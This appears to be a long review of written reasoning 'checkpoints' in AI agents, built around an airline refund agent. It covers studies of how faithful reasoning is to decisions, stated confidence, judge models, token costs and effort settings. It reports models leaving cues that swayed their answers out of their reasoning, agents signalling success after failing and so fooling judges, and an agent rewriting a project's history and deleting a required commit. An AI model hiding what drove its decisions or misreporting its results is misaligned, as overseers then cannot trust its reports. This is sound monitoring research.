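Decisions that broke the rule made up only 11.3% of Haiku's readable decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek's, so the paper's title makes the problem sound more common than it was. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Wang looked for broken rules only among decisions that differed from the reference, and counted a bad equity estimate as the cause whenever there was one.

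In 99.5% of the cases where Haiku broke the rule, it made a more cautious move than the rule required. Wang takes this as evidence of a bias against risk. But Wang doesn't report how often the rule required a raise, and if it usually did, nearly every violation had to be cautious. The rule also wasn't really Haiku's own, because its wording came from the prompt. It doesn't account for the number of opponents or the cards still to come, so calling with a weak hand may have been reasonable. The log is still misleading, because it records the rule as the basis for a decision that Haiku made on other grounds.

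When Wang gave Haiku a stricter prompt, which told it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. For the refund agent, software could compare the booking age in the note with the 24-hour limit and flag any decision that didn't match the result.

### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

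Some checkpoints require the agent to state its confidence, in the hope that it will hold back when its confidence is low. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the confidence they state. The models could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. The prompt stated the value of λ, which ranged up to 100.

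If c is the model's stated confidence, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c)λ.

This is above zero only if

c > λ/(1 + λ).

A model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1, more than 91% sure if it is 10, and more than 99% sure if it is 100.

The models answered almost every question regardless of the penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled to the size of the penalty.

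| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score | Score if software applied the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 19.2% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.761 | 11.9% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but this made almost no difference. Software that applied the threshold to the same stated confidence did much better, as the last column shows.

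The paper concludes that models often know how uncertain they are but don't act on it. The results on these hard questions support only the claim that models don't act on their uncertainty. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 47 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. Abstaining from every question would have scored 0, which is higher than any of the ten models scored even with the software threshold. So the models answered too often partly because they were overconfident. But between 38% and 88% of their decisions were also inconsistent with the confidence they stated.

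These were exam questions, not agent tasks, and asking for a confidence score can change a model's behaviour. In Unlu's experiment, it made the model decline requests when it should have asked a question or requested access.

If a wrong refund costs the airline nine times what a correct automatic one saves, λ is 9 and the agent should pay only when it is more than 90% sure. An agent that writes "70% sure" may pay anyway, so the software should compare the stated confidence with the 90% threshold and send cases that fall short to a human. The software can't correct an inflated figure, however, and Smith's agent predicted higher scores for itself than it earned.

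### Hints the agent doesn't mention

An agent can follow its stated reasoning and carry out its decision, yet leave out what led to that decision. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention it.

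In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion or a piece of code that supposedly graded the answer. According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a long note isn't necessarily complete.

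*Lie to Me* repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted these rates better than model size did.

These rates also depend on the classifier used to measure them. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases from that experiment. A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in 74.4% of cases. The figure was 82.6% when a panel of language models reviewed the cases the search had missed, and 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. For DeepSeek-R1, the panel method gave 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%. Both are far above Anthropic's 39%, though Anthropic's prompts and model version also differed.

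The classifiers disagreed most about hints in which someone suggests an answer. The panel method counted 97.3% of those cases as acknowledged, and Sonnet counted 53.9%. For example, a model might write "the professor suggested A" and then argue for A as if it had reached it independently. The panel method counted the mention as enough, while Sonnet's judgment depended on signs that the model had relied on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the models by one method and seventh by the other, so small differences between models in different papers mean little.

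How often a model acknowledges an influence also depends on which part of its output is checked. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of native reasoning but only 28.6% of visible answers. A prompted checkpoint is visible text, so it may omit an influence that the agent's hidden reasoning mentions. But those visible answers weren't responses to a request for reasons, and a checkpoint that asks for reasons might acknowledge influences more often.

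*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself. It argues that leaving out a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into steps, and a summary can be incomplete without being false. That is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but an airline that wants to know whether its agent favours journalists still needs the agent's reasoning to mention the newspaper.

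Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem on ordinary questions with nothing added. It found models that gave the same yes-or-no answer to logically contradictory questions and defended each answer with different reasoning. Models trained to reason did this less often.

### Influences that arrive through tools

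Hint experiments usually put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. The refund agent, for example, might learn about the newspaper from a customer record it looks up. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location matters. They asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and gave them information about the user's leanings.

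The information came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. For each model, they calculated

U = F(1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that matched the user's leaning and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. If half the answers match and the reasoning admits to tailoring in 40% of those, then U is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. In other words, 30% of all answers suit the user without the reasoning admitting it.

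All 15 models were less likely to admit to tailoring when the information came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the user's views. U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. When a second model relabelled the data, the pattern was the same but the rates of admission were higher.

When an answer matches a cue that the model doesn't mention, the match may be a coincidence. Half of the cues favoured one side of each question and half the other, so a model that ignored them and picked a side would match about half of them and have no influence to admit. Overall, between 43% and 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues reduced the number of coincidences by using only questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue, but some probably remain. The match rate was lowest for raw material from tools, where models also admitted influence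 least often, so coincidences may explain part of the difference in admission rates.

They also told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer, an instruction that resembles a checkpoint. The gap in openness between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about information in the user's message. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek models became more open about tool results. Telling models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points in either direction.

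The experimenters wrote the tool call themselves and tested only the model's next reply. This test is closer to an agent's situation than an exam question is, but it doesn't cover a complete run.

### When a model can't do without its reasoning

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that most hint experiments test the cases where reasoning is least informative. If the hint is simply "the answer is A", a model can use it without writing any reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments with harder hints, such as one that gives the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

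METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B math problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with one of 131 clues. The answers were whole numbers, which the models were unlikely to guess, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. METR also measured how well each model could solve each clue without reasoning.

Among 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have hidden what it did. It counted reasoning as faithful if the model either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. A model that wrote "in a dream I saw I was supposed to multiply 8 and 2" and finished the calculation would count as faithful. Under a stricter rule that required mentioning the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues. So the result shows that models write down the work they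 need to do, but not that they acknowledge the clue it came from.

METR had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which may have made the models more open about using them. But the results held up when METR made a modest attempt to get the models to hide their reasoning.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, then read the problems, the reasoning and the answers without seeing the clues. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which the first model had used a clue, and correctly judged that it hadn't in 96.2% of the others. It did almost as well when the clues were so easy that the first model needed no reasoning to use them. A correct answer to a very hard problem probably looks suspicious when the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. A refund decision gives a reader much less evidence, because there is a plausible argument for either outcome in almost any close case.

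The refund agent may need to write out its calculation of the booking's age, and METR's results suggest that such calculations will usually appear in its reasoning. But the fact that a customer is a journalist can influence its decision without appearing there. The best way to detect that influence is to run the same case with and without the mention of the newspaper and compare the decisions.

### Whether the text misleads a judge

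Developers often use a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded, and the judge may read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting only the reasoning, while leaving every action and result unchanged, could make model judges mark many more failed runs as successful. Those rewrites were meant to make the agent look better, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary checkpoint inflates a judge's verdicts.

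Unaltered reasoning may help a judge slightly. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna estimate how far each answer had been tailored to the user, with and without the model's reasoning. With the reasoning, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time. The reasoning added 1 to 2 percentage points when the information about the user came from the user's message, and made no clear difference when it came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, gained 2 to 3 points in both cases. But detecting tailoring is a different task from deciding whether an agent has succeeded.

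Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on a simulated support desk that handles refunds. Mohammadi took correct runs and introduced a single fault into each, such as paying the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. That sounds useful until one looks at the matching correct runs, which it flagged just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures

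D = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of matching correct runs flagged),

which was zero for this judge.

The same model flagged all 200 of these faults, and none of 100 correct runs, when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. The steps included tool calls and their results as well as the agent's thoughts, so the written reasoning may have contributed little to the improvement. The judge was still poor at checking what the agent wrote to the customer. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught one of the four promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

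Tool calls, like prose, can make failed work look finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested judges on runs where an agent had failed but signalled success. On τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, no judge ranked real and false successes correctly more than 65% of the time, even with a full description of the task. Judges also failed on AppWorld, where agents write no closing message. The judges took a long series of tool calls as a sign that the agent had completed the task, whether or not any of the calls had changed anything.

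An airline's judge should therefore look for the eligibility check in the tool log and give no credit for a note that says "eligibility confirmed". A simple rule checker in Mohammadi's experiment caught every refund that lacked the check. To test whether its agent's notes inflate the verdicts, the airline could have the judge assess refunds with known correct outcomes twice, once with the notes and once without. If the judge passes more of the wrong refunds when it can read the notes, the notes are inflating its verdicts. The same comparison would work with human reviewers if each reviewer sees only one version of a case.

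## What checkpoints cost in tokens, time and money

A checkpoint costs more than its length suggests, because the model usually reads the text again at every later step. Suppose an agent writes k tokens at each of n steps and keeps them all in its context. It writes nk tokens in total. The model rereads the first note n − 1 times, the next one n − 2 times, and the last one not at all, so the number of tokens it rereads is

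k[(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 + 0] = kn(n − 1)/2.

An agent that writes a 200-token checkpoint at each of 30 steps, and rereads all its earlier checkpoints each time, writes 6,000 tokens and rereads 87,000. Doubling the number of steps would double the writing but roughly quadruple the rereading.

### Caching and dropping old notes

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic charges $15 per million output tokens and $3 per million input tokens, so the notes cost 9 cents to write and another 26 cents to reread. Caching lowers the cost of rereading. The provider stores its processing of the context, charging $3.75 per million tokens to store new text and $0.30 per million each time the model reads that text again. All the notes except the last go into the cache once, which makes 5,800 tokens at the storage price and 81,200 at the lower one. Rereading then costs just under 5 cents, and the total falls from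 35 cents to 14. Some newer models have a larger discount; on Claude Opus 5.5, for example, a cached read costs a twentieth of the input price instead of a tenth.

A slow agent can lose the caching discount. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, the cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of a request. If a response takes four minutes, the next request has to start within about a minute to use the cache. A refund agent that waits ten minutes for a supervisor's approval will have to cache its whole context again.

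A checkpoint that needs its own model call is more expensive. When the agent uses a think tool, for example, the software must send the whole context back to the model before the agent can act. If the context averages 20,000 tokens, the model rereads 600,000 tokens over 30 extra calls. Even at the cached price, this costs 18 cents, twice as much as writing the notes. Asking for the note and the action in the same response avoids the extra call.

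Builders can also remove old notes so the model doesn't reread them. According to Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation, some Claude models do this automatically with native reasoning, while others keep it in the context, where Anthropic charges for it again as input. But removing text can cost more than it saves, because clearing old reasoning invalidates the cache from that point on, according to Anthropic's *Context editing* documentation. Suppose the refund agent deletes a 200-token note that comes before 5,000 tokens of cached tool results. Caching those results again costs $3.45 more per million tokens than rereading them, so the agent would have to make almost 290 more calls to recover the extra cost.

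If earlier reasoning is dropped, the model may also have to redo that work, and Anthropic warns that output can increase significantly. But in the locked-file task, agents kept most of the benefit of reasoning even when the software deleted each note before the next turn, because they wrote a new one every time.

In real coding runs, rereading is the largest expense, even with caching. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded eight models on SWE-bench Verified, with four runs per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reads cost more than output in every phase, although each output token costs 50 times as much at list prices (Bai and colleagues give the ratio as about 80). Much of what the model rereads is code and test output, so a short note adds little by itself. It becomes expensive if it leads the agent to take more steps, because the agent rereads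 everything at each step. This is the main reason Smith's full scaffold used 7 to 8 times as many tokens as independent attempts.

### Waiting time

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, add the user's waiting time to the bill:

total cost = token charges + wN/(3600r),

where N is the number of tokens the model generates, r is its speed in tokens per second, and w is the user's hourly wage. They set w at $33.54, the mean US wage. At 60 tokens per second, the 6,000 tokens of notes take 100 seconds to write. That is 93 cents of the user's time, compared with 14 cents for the tokens.

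The formula holds only if someone sits idle while the agent writes. This is roughly true of a customer in a chat, but not of a developer who leaves a coding agent running overnight. The formula also leaves out the time tools take. *Second Thought* avoids some of the delay by having the agent write the extra text while a tool runs.

### Cost per success

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) combines cost and accuracy in one figure,

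cost per success = C/R,

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent needs 1/R of them on average to get one success.

Suppose a checkpoint raises the success rate from 50% to 55% and the cost of an attempt by 40%. If an attempt originally costs 1 unit, the cost per success rises from 1/0.50 = 2.0 units to 1.4/0.55, or about 2.55. To keep it at 2.0, the success rate would also have to rise by 40%, to 70%. The instruction that made coding agents compare several approaches clearly raised the cost per success, since it more than doubled their reasoning and success fell slightly.

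A costlier success can still be worth buying. Cost per success treats a failure as a wasted attempt and nothing worse, which is reasonable for a coding agent that can run tests and try again. But the refund agent can't take back a payment. Let V be the value of a right decision and L the loss from a wrong one. The checkpoint in the example adds 0.05(V + L) to the expected value of each decision and costs an extra 0.4 units, so it is worth having if

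V + L > 0.4/0.05 = 8 units.

If an attempt without the checkpoint costs 10 cents, the threshold is 80 cents. A wrong refund usually costs an airline far more than that.

### How much text an agent could do without

Zeng and colleagues tried to measure how much of what agents write is unnecessary. They had a language model read complete runs and mark text that the agent could have left out without losing useful work. It sorted this waste into four kinds:

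- *Restate*: the agent repeats what is already in its context, such as a policy from the system prompt.
- *Duplicate-Fetch*: it looks up information again that hasn't changed.
- *Padding*: it writes preambles, sign-offs or a description of what it is about to do.
- *Detour*: it explores something that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary.

They kept detours apart from the other three kinds, which they call strict waste, because an agent often can't know in advance that a path leads nowhere.

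The study covered Kimi-K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The tasks came from τ²-bench, SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas and Claw-Eval, a set of general agent tasks. About 18% of output tokens were waste, and detours made up the largest share of that waste for almost every model. Waste differed more between benchmarks than between models. For every model except Kimi-K3, the comparison covers only visible replies and tool calls.

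To check whether the judge had correctly identified unnecessary text, Zeng and colleagues deleted the marked text from Kimi-K3's runs and let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting strict waste a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through did not change the share of tasks solved. On MCP-Atlas, deleting it after the second or third turn made almost no difference.

Deleting the agent's written text after the first turn on MCP-Atlas lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The deleted text was typically 111 tokens long. The agent had had little time to fetch anything twice, so most of this text was presumably restatement and padding. Restating a task at the start may therefore be more useful than it looks.

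They also tested whether deleting the marked text from earlier reasoning changed the agent's next action. For each turn, they generated 16 next actions with the text and 16 without it. They measured the distance between two actions a and b as

d(a, b) = 1 − |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|,

where T(a) is the set of tokens in action a. Two commands that share three of their five distinct tokens are 0.4 apart. A turn counted as changed if the distances between the two groups were significantly larger than the distances within them.

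| Text deleted from earlier reasoning | Turns changed, SWE-bench Verified | Turns changed, MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Marked waste | 3.0% | 10.5% |
| All reasoning | 25.0% | 37.9% |

The 3.0% is below the chance rate, so it isn't evidence of an effect. Pooling all the SWE-bench turns revealed an effect, but it was tiny compared with the agent's ordinary variation. On MCP-Atlas, some of the marked text evidently mattered.

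In a final experiment, while the agent worked, a judge deleted restatement and padding from its reasoning at every turn. Kimi-K3 then chose its action again based on the shortened reasoning.

| Reasoning deleted | Solved, SWE-bench Verified | Solved, MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restatement and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

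The agent thus needed some of its reasoning, but could do without nearly half of it with little or no loss of accuracy. The procedure doesn't save money, because Kimi-K3 still wrote the full reasoning, a judge had to read it, and Kimi-K3 had to generate the action a second time. To save tokens, a model would have to learn not to write the unnecessary text. Builders can avoid some of that text by not using checkpoints that tell the agent to restate the policy after the first turn, since this is the kind of text that the experiment deleted.

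### Paying for more reasoning

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much native reasoning they do. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 at four settings on the same tasks. Low effort used 1.48 million fewer tokens than no reasoning and succeeded slightly more often. High effort used 0.99 million more tokens than low effort and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Maximum effort used another 0.80 million tokens without a measurable improvement, and 81% of those extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same.

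The judge still classed 66% of the reasoning at maximum effort as useful, so reasoning can stop improving results well before it becomes obviously wasteful. A person reading the agent's notes might find them all sensible and still be paying for reasoning that doesn't improve the results.

Switching reasoning off saved nothing because the agents wrote more in replies and tool calls or made more model calls. On SWE-bench Verified and the retail tasks, Kimi-K3 wrote about 12 times as many tokens in replies and tool calls with no reasoning as at low effort. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-luna, on tasks it solved at every setting, averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of tool use, Claude Sonnet 5 used the fewest tokens per solved task at medium effort, with 9,741 compared with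 13,274 at low effort and 11,652 at high.

High effort can be wasteful on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues compared costs across effort settings on tasks that a model solved at every setting. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. The number of model calls nearly doubled, and charges for input rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Some of the extra activity was the agent reading the official fix in the project's history, which it did on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

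Agents also checked their own work more at higher effort, whether they eventually passed or failed. In one task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it checked more, rewrote the project's history and removed a commit that the external test required.

More effort can also appear to make results worse. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next setting up, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. But each task ran only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggested that such reversals happen about as often as chance would produce. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used models that are now old, reports that higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

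### Overthinking

An agent can write a great deal without overthinking, at least as Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, use the word. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback from its environment. They describe three patterns in software-repair runs:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and does very little.
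- In rogue actions, it issues a chain of dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In premature disengagement, it stops because it has predicted the outcome and doesn't check.

A language model scored each run from 0 to 10 for these patterns without knowing whether the fix had worked. Across 19 models, those with higher scores solved fewer issues. This doesn't establish that overthinking caused the failures, because smaller models tended to have higher scores and would probably solve fewer issues anyway. Giving up early is also close to a failure in itself, so its link to failure isn't surprising.

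OpenAI's o1 produced more reasoning at high effort than at low effort, but its average overthinking score was slightly lower (2.43 versus 2.77). Cuadron and colleagues describe the difference as 35%, although these averages differ by only 14%.

The agent solved 29.1% of issues for $1,400 at high effort and 21.0% for $400 at low effort, so each success cost about 2.5 times as much at high effort. With two low-effort attempts, keeping the one with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3% for $800. With three, it solved 30.3% for $1,200. These figures exclude the cost of the scoring model.

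Changing the interface helped more. When o1 at high effort could call tools through its built-in format instead of writing the calls as text, it solved 47.7% of issues, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. The gain was much smaller on a different benchmark, from 36% to 41% success. A builder whose agent plans too much might look at how it calls tools before adding or removing checkpoints.

### Writing checkpoints only where they help

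Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an external check fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, but it made four of the eight models more expensive. The improvement in success is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy can use a reliable check to decide whether to make a second attempt. A task counts as solved if either attempt passes, so the policy could hardly do worse than the highest setting alone. The refund agent has no such check to run before it pays.

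Agents are poor at judging how much work a task needs. When Sun and colleagues let models choose an effort level based on the task description, the models did no better overall than if the level had been picked at random. Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict their own token use. The predictions were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best. For two older Claude models, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

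Training works better. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, taught Qwen3.5-9B to skip reasoning at turns where its earlier reasoning was enough. They took successful runs and deleted the reasoning from one turn at a time. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an action. They accepted a deletion only if, for the action at that turn and every later one,

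ℓ(with the reasoning) − ℓ(without it) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small threshold. A deletion thus had to leave the whole rest of the run about as likely as before. They then trained the model on the shortened runs and continued with reinforcement learning that used the same test. The table compares the result with the same kind of training on full reasoning.

| Benchmark | Success, full reasoning (%) | Success, selective reasoning (%) | Reduction in reasoning tokens (%) | Turns without reasoning (%) |
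|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 74.6 | 73.3 | 32.3 | 69.7 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 52.0 | 53.4 | 80.2 | 55.7 |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 65.3 | 65.1 | 46.4 | 52.2 |
| DeepSearch (research questions) | 35.8 | 35.0 | 62.0 | 5.8 |

Success barely changed on any benchmark. On DeepSearch, the agent still reasoned at nearly every turn, so the saving there came from shorter reasoning.

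Cheng and colleagues also gave the untrained model a think tool. Compared with an ordinary ReAct agent, it wrote less reasoning and succeeded slightly less often on three of the benchmarks, but wrote more and succeeded slightly more often on ScienceWorld. Making reasoning optional was not enough to teach this model when to use it.

Other training experiments had similar results. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), agents did best on each task when they planned at some intermediate frequency, rather than at every step or never. *Ada-RS* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason before only some of its tool calls, with little loss of accuracy.

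Uncertainty is another possible trigger for a checkpoint. *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) describes software that regularly estimates how certain a model is of its answer. When certainty is high, the software blocks words such as "Wait" and "But", which often begin another round of checking. This method is for single questions. An agent can also be certain of a wrong answer because it has misread the booking.

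How the agent responds to its uncertainty also matters. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tested self-reflection in forecasts of armed conflict. Giving the model terms for different kinds of uncertainty barely helped, but forecasts improved when each kind led to a different corrective action. The refund agent, for example, should look up the booking time if it is unsure of it and ask a colleague if it is unsure how a rule applies, rather than just write "I am unsure" in both cases.

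None of these experiments triggered a checkpoint according to how much damage an action could do, but the arithmetic is simple. If a checkpoint costs c and lowers the chance of a wrong action by q, and a wrong action loses L, the checkpoint is worth writing when

qL > c.

A 200-token note costs 0.3 cents to write at the Sonnet 4.6 price. If it prevents one wrong payment in 1,000 and each wrong payment loses $200, it saves 20 cents on average. Before a booking lookup, where a mistake perhaps means paying a cent for another lookup, the same improvement would save a thousandth of a cent. The airline's software can recognise a payment call by its name, so it can trigger the note without relying on the agent's judgement. But the airline has to measure q on its own cases, because self-critique can also spoil right decisions, which may make q negative.
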